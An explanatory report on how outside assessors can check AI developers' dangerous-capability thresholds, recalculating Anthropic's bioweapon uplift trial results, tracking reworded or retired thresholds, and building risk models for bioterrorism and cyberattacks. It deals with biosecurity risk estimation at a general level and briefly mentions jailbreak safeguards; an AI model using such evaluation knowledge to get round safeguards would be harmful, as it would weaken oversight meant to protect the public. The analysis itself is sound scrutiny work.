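Outside review of this kind is still partly at the developer's discretion. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy provides for a public risk report every three to six months, but thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that it requires external review only "in certain circumstances". Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky has defended this caution, arguing that external reviews are high-stakes and experimental. thezvi replies that the reports don't delay releases, so there is little reason not to review them, and worries that reviews will come too late when new models appear every two months.

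Suppose the chatbot developer lets an outside biologist read the specialists' reasoning for the 60% threshold. She can confirm that the reasoning exists and that the public summary describes it fairly. If the files are dated, she can check whether the panel settled on 60% before the test. She can also judge whether the reasoning is convincing, provided she has the expertise and enough time.

The biologist can't vouch for anything the developer didn't show her. The model in that example scored 35%. If an early draft had set the threshold at 30%, and the developer raised it to let the model pass and left that draft out of the folder, she could honestly give a favourable account of the new threshold. She also can't confirm that the panel's data were correct unless she has seen the data as well as the reasoning.

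Readers of her statement know that one qualified person found the argument convincing, but they can't tell whether another specialist would agree, how much the 60% depends on a particular assumption, or how to recalculate it for the next model. How much her statement should add to their confidence also depends on her independence and her record.

Comments on redactions are easy to misread. A reviewer who agrees that a passage was too dangerous to publish is judging the harm of publishing it, and its argument could still be poor. She tells readers more if she says that the missing passages don't weaken the conclusion, and more still if she says that she would have reached the same conclusion from the full text.

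### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and in November it reached agreements with four outside organisations.

An embedded evaluator might find the missing 30% draft, because they can ask the company's engineers how they arrived at a number and whether they considered others. A reader of the finished report can comment only on what is in it. The evaluator still needs permission to see the relevant files, and OpenAI has kept the right to withhold information.

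Apollo and Transluce are limited in what they can publish, so better access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more. Transluce's first assessment concerns alignment tests, so even a very favourable report would not show that a biological threshold is sound. Its second assessment is more relevant, because it is due to cover release decisions.

### How approval works for automated driving

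Carmakers also keep much of their safety evidence confidential, but the limits their cars must meet can be public. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. A manufacturer gives the approval authority documents explaining the system's design and why it is free of unreasonable risk. It can keep more sensitive analysis on its own premises if it lets the authority's inspectors see it. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to publish any of this material.

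The pass marks, however, are in the regulation. When another vehicle cuts in ahead, for example, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the speed, in metres per second, at which the car is closing on the other vehicle. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the limit is 1.35 seconds. An outsider can work out the assumptions, which are a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and can argue that a good system ought to do better.

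Frontier AI developers often do the reverse, publishing the model's score and withholding the reason for the limit, which they usually chose themselves. Regulators could write the driving formula because the physics of braking is well understood, but nobody has an equally settled formula for how much a chatbot helps a weapon maker. That is a good reason for an AI threshold to be uncertain, but not for the developer to keep its reasoning secret from the authority.

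### Questions for a reviewer who has seen the full text

An assessor who can't obtain a derivation may still be able to question someone who has read it. A reviewer can answer most of these questions without revealing anything dangerous:

- Did you read the calculation behind the threshold, or only a description of it?
- Could you recalculate the value from what you saw, and did you try?
- Who chose the documents you received, and did the company refuse any that you asked for?
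- Did you see dated evidence that the company set the threshold before it had the model's score? Had it considered other values?
- Which assumption affects the threshold most, and would a reasonable change to it have put this model on the other side?
- Does anything the company removed from the public version weaken the conclusion?
- What did the company ask you to change or leave out of your own statement?

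## Checking a threshold against the public record

An assessor who can't obtain a threshold's derivation, or question anyone who has read it, can still check the threshold against public documents. The published figures are often enough to work out whether any model could reach the threshold, and whether the result differs from it by more than the margin of error. The developer's older documents can show whether it set the threshold before seeing the result, and whether it has changed the threshold since.

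A trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is a good example because Anthropic published an unusual amount about it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

Anthropic tested how much Claude would help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. It hired participants through two contractors, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a still-unpublished rubric.

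The control group scored 25% ± 13 on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13. Anthropic reported an uplift (the assisted score divided by the control score) of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. All participants also had critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail.

Anthropic compared these ratios with two thresholds. Its threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic has not published that analysis, so outsiders can only guess at the risk model behind the 2.8× figure. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not require ASL-3 safeguards, but that Opus 4 was "sufficiently close" to requiring them that it could not rule out the need.

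Anthropic has since replaced the trial. In the new one, reported in the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. This trial was meant to help decide whether a model needed the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, which concerns help for experts and state programmes. The contents list of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a virology protocol trial and another based on a "catastrophic biology scenario".

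### Can any model reach the threshold?

If 100% is a perfect score, the highest uplift any model could have achieved over a control group scoring 25% is 4× (100 ÷ 25), which is below the 5× threshold.

Soon after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) calculated in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that 5× would require a score of 125%. They allowed that this might make sense if the scale went beyond 100%, since Anthropic had not specified its range. Such a scale seems unlikely, because the scores are percentages and the highest individual score that Anthropic mentioned from an earlier run of the trial was 91%.

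The same calculation works for any ratio of scores that have a maximum. A threshold of 5× is reachable only if the control group scores 20% or less, and a threshold of 2.8× only if it scores about 36% or less. In this trial, a model could have reached the 2.8× threshold, which Anthropic needed to rule danger out, with a score of 70%. But no score could have reached the 5× threshold that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

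Anthropic gave an alternative to the 5× threshold, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", without defining raw uplift. There are at least three ways to read it:

- It could be the assisted score minus the control score. The assisted group would then need 105%, which is also impossible.
- It could be that difference divided by the assisted score, a formula that Ho and Berg suggest in a footnote, although they find it less natural. An uplift of 5× gives exactly 0.8 on this formula, so the alternative would be the same unreachable threshold in another form.
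- It could be an average score of 80% in the assisted group. In the card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it had registered that score in advance as a sign of ASL-3 capability. A model could reach this threshold, which works out at 3.2× against a control score of 25%. Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

The exact match between 5× and 0.8 supports the footnote's formula, but the earlier card supports the average score. Only Anthropic can confirm which is correct, and whether the trial had a working upper threshold depends on the answer.

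The Sonnet 3.7 card also helps explain how an impossible number got into the document. Anthropic's threat analysis had produced 5× and 2.8× for a "real-world" uplift trial, which would also test hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Very few unaided novices would succeed in such a trial. If 2% did, a 5× uplift would mean a 10% success rate, far below the 100% maximum. Anthropic then adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for written plans, where the control group was already earning 25% of the marks.

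Anthropic called this choice conservative, presumably because it thought a good plan is much easier to produce than a weapon, so a limit suited to real attempts would be strict when applied to written plans. That may be right, but the ratio can also understate uplift. Suppose a plan had two steps, and a group's score was its chance of getting each one right. The control group would get both right about 6% of the time (0.25²) and the Opus 4 group about 40% of the time (0.63²), an uplift of 6.4×. Real plans have more steps, and the steps aren't independent, so 6.4× is not an estimate of real uplift. But the example shows that a modest ratio between partial scores can accompany a much larger ratio between rates of complete success.

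Laboratory evidence could show which effect is stronger, but Anthropic had little of it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, so there may have been little room for Claude to improve their results. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger follow-up laboratory study.

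### Does the verdict survive the margin of error?

The 2.53× is a ratio of two averages, each based on about nine people, and different people would have produced different averages. The ratio is most sensitive to the control score, because that score is the smaller number and the other scores are divided by it.

An assessor can estimate the uncertainty with a pocket calculator. The usual method works on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling and a halving as changes of equal size:

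1. For each group, divide the standard error (how far the average would typically vary from one sample of people to another) by the average.
2. Square the two results, add them and take the square root.
3. Multiply by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, and raise e to that power.
4. Divide the reported uplift by the answer to get the lower end of the interval, and multiply to get the upper end.

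The first step is difficult because Anthropic does not say what "±" means. If the 13 is a standard deviation, it describes how much individual participants differed, and the standard error for nine people is 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points. If the 13 is a 95% margin of error on the average, the standard error is 13 ÷ 1.96, or 6.6 points.

For Opus 4 on the first reading, the relative errors are 0.173 for the control group and 0.069 for the assisted group. They combine to 0.187, which gives a factor of 1.44 and an interval from 1.8× to 3.6×. The other intervals are calculated the same way.

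| Model | Reported uplift | 95% interval if ± is a standard deviation | 95% interval if ± is a 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53× | 1.8× to 3.6× | 1.4× to 4.4× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70× | 1.2× to 2.5× | 0.9× to 3.0× |

(The 4.4× is above the ceiling of 4× because the ceiling depends on the control score, which is itself uncertain.)

For Opus 4, the interval includes 2.8× on either reading, so the trial could not show that the model was below the threshold, even though its score was. Anthropic accordingly released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg, who criticized how little Anthropic had explained, thought this decision largely justified. But anyone who had treated 2.8× as a pass mark would have expected Anthropic to release Opus 4 under the weaker standard.

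The verdict on Sonnet 4 depends on what ± means. If it is a standard deviation, the whole interval is below the 2.8× threshold and the trial supports Anthropic's conclusion. If it is a 95% margin, the interval runs from no uplift to slightly above the threshold, and the trial alone can't rule out a dangerous level of uplift.

Anthropic did not define the ± symbol in the text about the trial, in the graph's caption, or when it described the trial again that September. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of clearly harmful requests. Each response is either harmless or not, so the standard deviation of individual responses would be about 12 points, and the 0.30 must describe the uncertainty of the average. If Anthropic used the symbol the same way throughout, the wider intervals are the better guide. This is weak evidence, though, because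 a different team may have written the biology results.

Sonnet 4's true uplift could be higher than 1.70× for two other reasons. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model, which it thought was probably less capable than the released one. Both ratios also appear to use the same control score, so if the control group happened to do unusually well, both are too low. With a control score of 20%, Sonnet 4's uplift would have been 2.1× and Opus 4's 3.15×. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision, and it also had other evidence for that decision.

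The comparison between the two models is better supported. The Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group, and the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points even on the wider reading. Anthropic therefore had good reason to believe that Opus 4 helped people more, even if the 2.8× figure is uncertain.

With the same averages and spread of scores, a trial with about 13 people per group would have put Sonnet 4's wider interval entirely below 2.8×. Opus 4's score was so close to the threshold that telling them apart would have taken about 120 people per group on the narrower reading and about 270 on the wider one. With groups as small as the trial's, a model would have needed an almost perfect score to be clearly above 2.8× on the narrower reading, and even a perfect score would not have been enough on the wider one.

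These intervals are approximate because the method is rough for such small groups. They also don't account for disagreement between graders or any uncertainty in the 2.8× figure.

### Did the threshold come before the result?

A developer that picks a threshold after seeing the score can set it to suit the decision. The Opus 4 card gives no date for the 2.8× threshold, but an assessor can date it from the previous card. Anthropic had already published both ratios in the Sonnet 3.7 card, before it reported anything about Opus 4.

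The record is less clear for Sonnet 3.7 itself. Anthropic wrote that it had pre-registered the 80% score, and that scores below 50% would suggest mistakes in several key steps. It attributed the two ratios to "further threat analysis" but did not say whether that analysis came before or after the trial. Sonnet 3.7 produced an uplift of about 2.1× in that trial.

The older limits lead to much the same conclusions as the ratios when applied to the later models. Sonnet 4's 42% is below 50%, and Opus 4's 63% is in the uncertain zone between 50% and 80%. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that Anthropic did not switch to ratios to get a particular answer.

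However, Deloitte updated its scoring rubric between the two cards. Sonnet 3.7's uplift fell from about 2.1× to 1.53× under the new rubric, while the threshold stayed at 2.8×. If the new rubric lowered Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the old one would have given about 3.5×, well over the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. Anthropic could reply that 2.8× was always meant to describe real-world uplift, so the right rubric is whichever one measures that more accurately. That would be a fair answer, but Anthropic would need to explain why the new rubric is better, and the card includes no such explanation.

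In the replacement trial, Anthropic pre-registered two results for Opus 4.5 that it would treat as an important signal of increasing capability: an uplift of more than 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. The model's uplift was 1.97×, and the protocols averaged 5.8 critical failures. The assisted group scored 0.668, which implies a control score of about 0.34, so an assisted score about one percentage point higher would have taken the uplift past 2×.

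Anthropic had said in the same card that these limits were highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and that it might change them. In the next card, for Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered the limit for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8 after "further analysis and consultation with experts". It said the new figure better represented the obstacles people face when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. The 2× uplift limit no longer appeared. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model was on the safe side of both failure limits.

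If each of the 18 possible failures occurred independently and at the same rate, a group averaging 4.5 critical failures would produce a protocol with none about 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸), and a group averaging 1.8 would do so about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). This supports Anthropic's view that the old limit of 4.5 was cautious. But Anthropic introduced 4.5 as a warning signal, and it calls 1.8 a rule-out threshold. If roughly one expert in seven could write a protocol with no critical failures at 1.8, that seems late to stop ruling the capability out.

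Comparing successive cards also shows smaller changes. Opus 4.5's results in this trial were 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures in its own card, but 0.61 and 5.6 in the Opus 4.6 card, where Anthropic does not explain the difference. In another test, models try to design DNA fragments that evade the screening used by gene synthesis companies. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, a model reached the threshold if its designs for at least one pathogen evaded "multiple" screening methods. For Opus 4.6, the high-concern threshold requires them to evade all the methods. No model reached either version, so the change has not yet affected a verdict, but an assessor should record it before a model reaches one.

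### Tests that developers retire

A developer can also leave a threshold where it is and stop using the test. In METR's "Deduplicate Data" task, a model has to write an efficient program that finds near-identical lines in a file. Anthropic counted a run as successful if it scored at least 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, and set the threshold at 20% of runs. It considered a model below that threshold unable to do software work that takes people two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 runs and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both crossed the threshold. Anthropic then declared the test "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation", and the task is missing from the tests it listed for Opus 4.5.

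Retiring the test was logically sound, since a high score on a rule-out test is inconclusive. But the developer has lost evidence for safety, and its confidence should fall unless it replaces that evidence with something equally strong. If every crossed threshold leads only to a retired test, no series of results can count as evidence of danger.

Anthropic's assessment of its models' research ability came to rely mainly on the opinions of a few employees rather than a measured threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of AI research tasks, just over the rule-out threshold of 0.6, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model had roughly reached the predefined limits. It turned to a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that most of its automated tests of research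 ability no longer provided useful evidence. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3, but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for its successors.

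Biology tests have also disappeared. Anthropic listed its 33 bioweapons knowledge questions among the tests for Opus 4.5, but the card's biology results give no score for them. The next card no longer listed the questions, and in it Anthropic explained that it had omitted tests that were saturated and could no longer rule a capability in or out. Of the three tests recorded earlier, these questions were the only one on which Sonnet 4 was clearly below the threshold.

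Claims that a test is "saturated" are worth checking. The word normally means that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Anthropic applied it to the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 because its models had passed the expert average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%. Anthropic kept reporting scores on the test, and Opus 4.6 later scored 48.3%. A test that is no longer useful for a particular threshold can still be a good measure of progress, which is a reason to keep publishing the scores.

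### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

A developer can move a threshold that has no number by rewording it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August 2026 that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

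The new definition appeared in version 3.3 of Anthropic's scaling policy. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces it from the card for Claude Opus 4.8. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic described the change as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and believed its past arguments that models fell short of the old definition would also apply to the new one.

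That belief is reasonable for a model that gives no significant help, since such a model can't replace a leading specialist either. But the two definitions differ over a model that helps a great deal without replacing anyone, and Anthropic has since described its models in almost those terms. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted in its risk report that attackers might gain a good deal from its models but still judged the models to be below the new threshold.

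"Significantly uplift" sounds much like "significantly help". Anthropic could answer that the old phrase was vague, that it always had novel weapons in mind, and that a model can greatly help a weapons team without helping it invent anything. ConductAtlas acknowledges that the new definition is also more specific. It objects that Anthropic alone decided that the meaning had stayed the same, and that a regulator or outside reviewer might disagree.

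When a developer says it has clarified a threshold, an assessor can test that claim by applying the old and new wordings to the same evidence. "Clarification" is a fair description if every model gets the same result under both. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer has moved the threshold, even if it had good reasons. Mythos 5 is the obvious model to try, though the test would be much more reliable with the unredacted evidence. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not asked for one.

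Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that it probably does not cross CB-2. They applied the new definition, so their agreement does not settle whether the old one would have given the same result. They were also uneasy that the evidence depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could have made the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic had outside testers assess a near-final version for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

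### Pre-registration

Researchers in medicine and psychology have a standard way of dealing with shifting thresholds. Before collecting any data, they write down what they will measure, how they will analyse it and what result would count for or against their hypothesis, then file the document with a registry that dates it. They can still change the plan later, but readers can see the change.

AI developers already describe some thresholds as registered in advance. Anthropic did so for the 80% score for Sonnet 3.7 and the two limits for Opus 4.5, but its accounts of those trials do not mention where it filed the registrations, so outsiders cannot check the timing. Its registrations can also be vague. In a trial for Opus 4.6, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write reports on new biological techniques. Anthropic had registered that it would need to see a significant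 difference between the groups with and without Claude, and at least some participants "fully succeeding". The group with Claude scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Whether this met the registered standard depends on what the graders meant by success, which the published description does not define.

A registration for the Opus 4 trial could have fitted on one page. It would have listed the rubric version and the number of people in each group, and defined raw uplift and the ± sign. It would also have needed a rule for results near the threshold. For example, Anthropic could have committed to apply ASL-3 safeguards unless the whole 95% interval was below 2.8×. Under that rule, Opus 4 would have received the safeguards without anyone having to decide what "sufficiently close" meant, and the decision on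 Sonnet 4 would have required no judgment either.

A developer can keep a threshold secret and still let a reviewer check it later. It can file the threshold with a government institute or an outside evaluator. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and a reviewer can later check the document against the hash. However, a developer could hash several documents with different thresholds and later produce the convenient one, so the registry should accept only one document per trial and keep a public list.

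Developers will still have good reasons to change a threshold, as Anthropic may have had with the critical failures. They can then report the next model's result against both the old and new limits. Anthropic came close to this for Opus 4.6 by printing both limits in the card, so outsiders can compare the model's result with either one.

Registering a threshold does not make it sensible. Anthropic had published the 5× threshold before it reported the Opus 4 trial, yet no model could have reached it in that trial. Whoever accepts a registration should first multiply the control group's score from an earlier trial or a small pilot by the proposed threshold, and check that the result is not above the maximum possible score.

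## Rebuilding the risk model behind a threshold

A threshold can pass every check against the public record and still be set at the wrong level. If a developer fixed a 2.8× limit in advance, ran a large trial and found an uplift of 2×, readers would know that the model was below the limit, but not how much extra risk a model at 2.8× would bring. They would need a risk model to estimate that.

Anthropic has a risk model but has not published it. In the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that "our best estimates for this rely on a probabilistic model" (quoted by Ho and Berg). Outsiders can still build a simple model themselves and work out what somebody would have to believe for 2.8× to be the right limit.

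### The chain from attackers to deaths

Risk models for deliberate attacks usually multiply four quantities:

expected deaths per year = number of possible attackers × chance that each one tries in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per successful attack

The first three together give the expected number of successful attacks a year. When that number is small, it is close to the annual probability of a successful attack. The baseline risk is this probability in a world without the AI model.

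Uplift normally enters at the third link, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If only some attackers use the model, the added risk is

baseline risk × share of attackers using the model × (uplift − 1).

Subtracting 1 leaves out the risk that would have existed anyway.

Here is an example with purely illustrative inputs. The baseline risk is 0.1% a year, half of attackers use the model, and a successful attack kills a million people. An uplift of 2.8× adds 0.1% × 0.5 × 1.8, or 0.09 percentage points a year, and an uplift of 5× adds 0.2 points. In expected deaths, that is 900 and 2,000 a year. (Most years would have no deaths at all. The 900 is a 0.09% chance of a million.)

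| Uplift | Added deaths a year, baseline risk of 0.1% | Added deaths a year, baseline risk of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 900 | 9 |
| 5× | 2,000 | 20 |

A reader who has only the ratio can't tell how strict the limit is. With the higher baseline, 2.8× looks lax for a commercial product, while even 5× might be strict with the lower one.

Developers have an understandable reason to prefer ratios. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are common in this field because there are no reliable estimates of rare, catastrophic events, which makes it hard to set a threshold for the risk itself. A trial can measure a ratio even if nobody knows the baseline. But a developer that calls a particular ratio acceptable is assuming something about the baseline, whether or not it says so.

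### Solving for the threshold

The same equation works in reverse. If someone decides how many added deaths a year to tolerate, then

threshold = 1 + tolerated deaths ÷ (baseline deaths per year × share of attackers using the model).

In the example, the baseline is 1,000 expected deaths a year (0.1% of a million). A tolerance of 100 added deaths is 20% of half that baseline, which gives a threshold of 1.2×. If the baseline were a hundred times lower, the same tolerance would give a threshold of 21×.

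A threshold therefore combines an estimate of risk with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats these as separate stages, as international risk management standards do. Separating them helps when people disagree. One critic of the 2.8× threshold may think attacks are more likely than Anthropic does, while another may accept Anthropic's estimate but tolerate fewer deaths. Evidence could change the first critic's mind but probably not the second's. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had combined a level of harm with a probability, so outsiders currently have to guess both the risk estimate and the level of risk the company accepts.

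In this simple model, an uplift of 5× adds about 2.2 times as much risk as an uplift of 2.8× (4 ÷ 1.8), whatever the baseline risk. If Anthropic's model has the same form, the level it called acceptable and the level it associated with significant additional risk differ by a little more than a factor of two in added risk. The published estimates of baseline risk are far less precise than that. Anthropic may have wanted a modest buffer between the two limits, but it's hard to see how it could have distinguished them using a risk model alone.

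The answer can also change if the risk model assumes that AI affects other links in the chain. If the AI model also made 50% more people willing to try, the risk from its users would rise by a factor of 4.2 (2.8 × 1.5), and the added risk in the example would be 0.16 points instead of 0.09. An uplift trial can't detect a change in willingness, because its organisers recruit all the participants.

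The second is what the developer compares its model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that compared the developer's model with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, to find out how much risk its release would add. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. A comparison between two AI models can't establish that, because both might help a great deal. As with Anthropic's comparisons against its own previous models, risk can also build up unnoticed. For example, three successive gains of 1.5× would each stay under a 2.8× limit but together reach about 3.4×.

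### Righetti's model of bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a complete chain of this kind, with a value for every input. It covers only the threat of an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. The inputs come from case studies of terrorism, comparisons with other fields, interviews, and a survey of experts and forecasters.

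The model splits possible attackers into three groups. The arrows show how the inputs change if AI becomes good at coaching people in laboratory work and planning attacks, and nobody adds new safeguards.

| Input | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money and education | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
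| Share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Righetti reports that the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Multiplying the inputs by hand gives 0.16% and 1.1%, so the published result follows from the published assumptions.

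Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the text defines it as a success rate. A hand calculation gives a result near 1.05% only if the row is a success rate, so the label must be wrong.

The more important problem is that the 2,000 deaths a year Righetti reports at baseline appears to be the median of the simulated results. Righetti puts deaths at about 2.5 million per epidemic, which would mean roughly 3,750 expected deaths a year. The expected value is the mean, and a few enormous epidemics pull it well above the median. The reported 90% range is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results roughly follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for quantities calculated by multiplication, that range implies a mean of 8,000 or 9,000. Someone who sets a tolerance in expected deaths and compares it with a median could therefore understate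 the risk about fourfold.

Because the inputs are public, an assessor can also put Anthropic's two ratios into Righetti's model. Suppose everyone without a biology PhD uses the AI model, their chance of making the virus rises by the stated ratio, and nothing else changes:

- An uplift of 2.8× raises the annual risk from 0.16% to 0.24%, which adds about 1,900 expected deaths a year at 2.5 million per epidemic.
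- An uplift of 5× raises it to 0.33% and adds about 4,200.

A fivefold uplift for novices only doubles the total risk, because biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of Righetti's baseline risk and they get no uplift in this calculation. If the novices also became twice as willing to try, as Righetti assumes for capable AI, the fivefold uplift would bring the risk to 0.54%.

Righetti's own threshold for a laboratory coach is stated as a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. AI reaches it if a randomised trial finds that it raises the share of science graduates who can complete the work over three months by 10 percentage points. From a starting point of 1%, that would be a rise to 11%, or an uplift of 11×. Using a difference makes it clearer how many people gain the ability, and it avoids ratios that no score could reach.

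Righetti's 90% range for the baseline risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a 70-fold difference. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model. Their median estimates were a little lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before giving their own numbers, which makes this agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, some gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

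### What forecasters expect from a fivefold uplift

Another way to connect a test result to a risk is to ask people to estimate the risk directly, without working through the chain. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

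The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures would cancel most of the increase, so a threshold for the unprotected model is a poor guide to the risk after release.

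*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, is the most direct published check on a limit such as 5× because it asked about an uplift ratio. Active Site, a non-profit, had run a laboratory trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to reconstructing a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. (With groups of nearly equal size, that is four people and five.) The survey asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median forecast probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

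That is slightly more than a doubling, close to what Righetti's inputs give for the same ratio. The two results aren't independent, since Righetti helped run the first survey and used its answers in the model. They also cover different events, because the later survey includes laboratory accidents and Righetti's model doesn't. Still, both suggest that total risk rises by much less than the uplift ratio, and that an assessor who applied the ratio to every attacker in the simple formula would overstate the increase.

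The forecasts warrant caution for two reasons. Before seeing the results of Active Site's trial, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed, a large uplift that did not appear. Virologists were also the least accurate forecasters.

The forecasts also didn't rise as the first survey implied they would. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virology team, an event the experts had associated with a risk of 1.5%. Yet the median baseline forecast in the later survey was still 0.3%. Those forecasters were different people answering a slightly different question, and they may have assumed that safeguards would work. But a developer that had derived a threshold from the first survey would have concluded that the risk had risen fivefold.

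### Cyberattacks

Cybercrime is much more common than bioterrorism, so modellers have more baseline data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models built for SaferAI, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

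The researchers broke each attack into steps and assumed that an attacker must succeed at all of them. Small gains at each step therefore multiply. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 60% at each of five steps would make the whole attack about 2.5 times as likely to work.

To convert test scores into these chances, Murray and colleagues asked experts how much an AI system that could solve a task of a given difficulty would help an attacker. Nine specialists gave estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. For the scenario both groups assessed, the language models' estimates implied less total risk than the humans' did, especially for more capable AI. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chances of success.

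In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but published them so that critics could say which estimates they disagree with.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain to convert companies' written cyber thresholds into dollars. The result depends heavily on the baseline, an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. On the paper's central assumptions, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an unrestricted public service would give them.

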